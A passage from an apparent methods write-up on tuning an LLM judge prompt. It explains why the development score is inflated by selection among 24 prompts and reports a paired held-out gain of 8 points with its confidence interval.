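| Gain on the same 150 items | 8 points (95% interval 1 to 15) |
| Passing every answer | 105 of 150, or 70%; kappa 0 |
| Most costly error | The final prompt passed 18 of the 45 answers that the expert failed |

The main result is the 80%. The number of candidates should include everything the team compared, such as other models, rating scales and pass thresholds, because the bias arises in any comparison of alternatives on the same labels, as Fang and colleagues point out. Without that number, a reader cannot estimate how much of the development score is due to luck. Here, the top score among 24 equally good prompts with a correlation of 0.6 would be about five points too high. The observed inflation is eight points, with a standard error of about five, so the team cannot tell whether reading the errors and copying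 the examples added to the inflation.

The development score belongs in the report even though it is inflated, because readers can then compare the search's apparent gain of 17 points with the held-out gain of 8. If the team later tunes another judge the same way and has no labels left to test it, this comparison gives a rough idea of how much of the new gain to believe.

Scoring both prompts on the same items makes the gain more precise. The final prompt was right on 21 items that the starting prompt got wrong, and wrong on nine that the starting prompt got right. The gain and its interval are

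$$\frac{21-9}{150} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{21+9-(21-9)^2/150}}{150} \approx 0.08 \pm 0.07$$

If the team had tested each prompt on a different set of 150 items, the margin of error would have been nearly ten points, and the team could not have ruled out that the tuning made no improvement. The 80% is also less impressive given that a judge could score 70% by passing every answer.

This test corresponds to the last stage of Explore, Select, Evaluate. A team with fewer labels could run an audit like Hu and Tang's, which used 64 items, but at an accuracy of 80% the margin of error would be about plus or minus ten points. With no held-out labels, the Bonferroni interval for the development score would run from about 73% to 100%. That interval would be valid only if the team had written all 24 prompts before looking at the labels. It had not done so in this case, so it would have to report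 the 88% as a development score with no valid interval.
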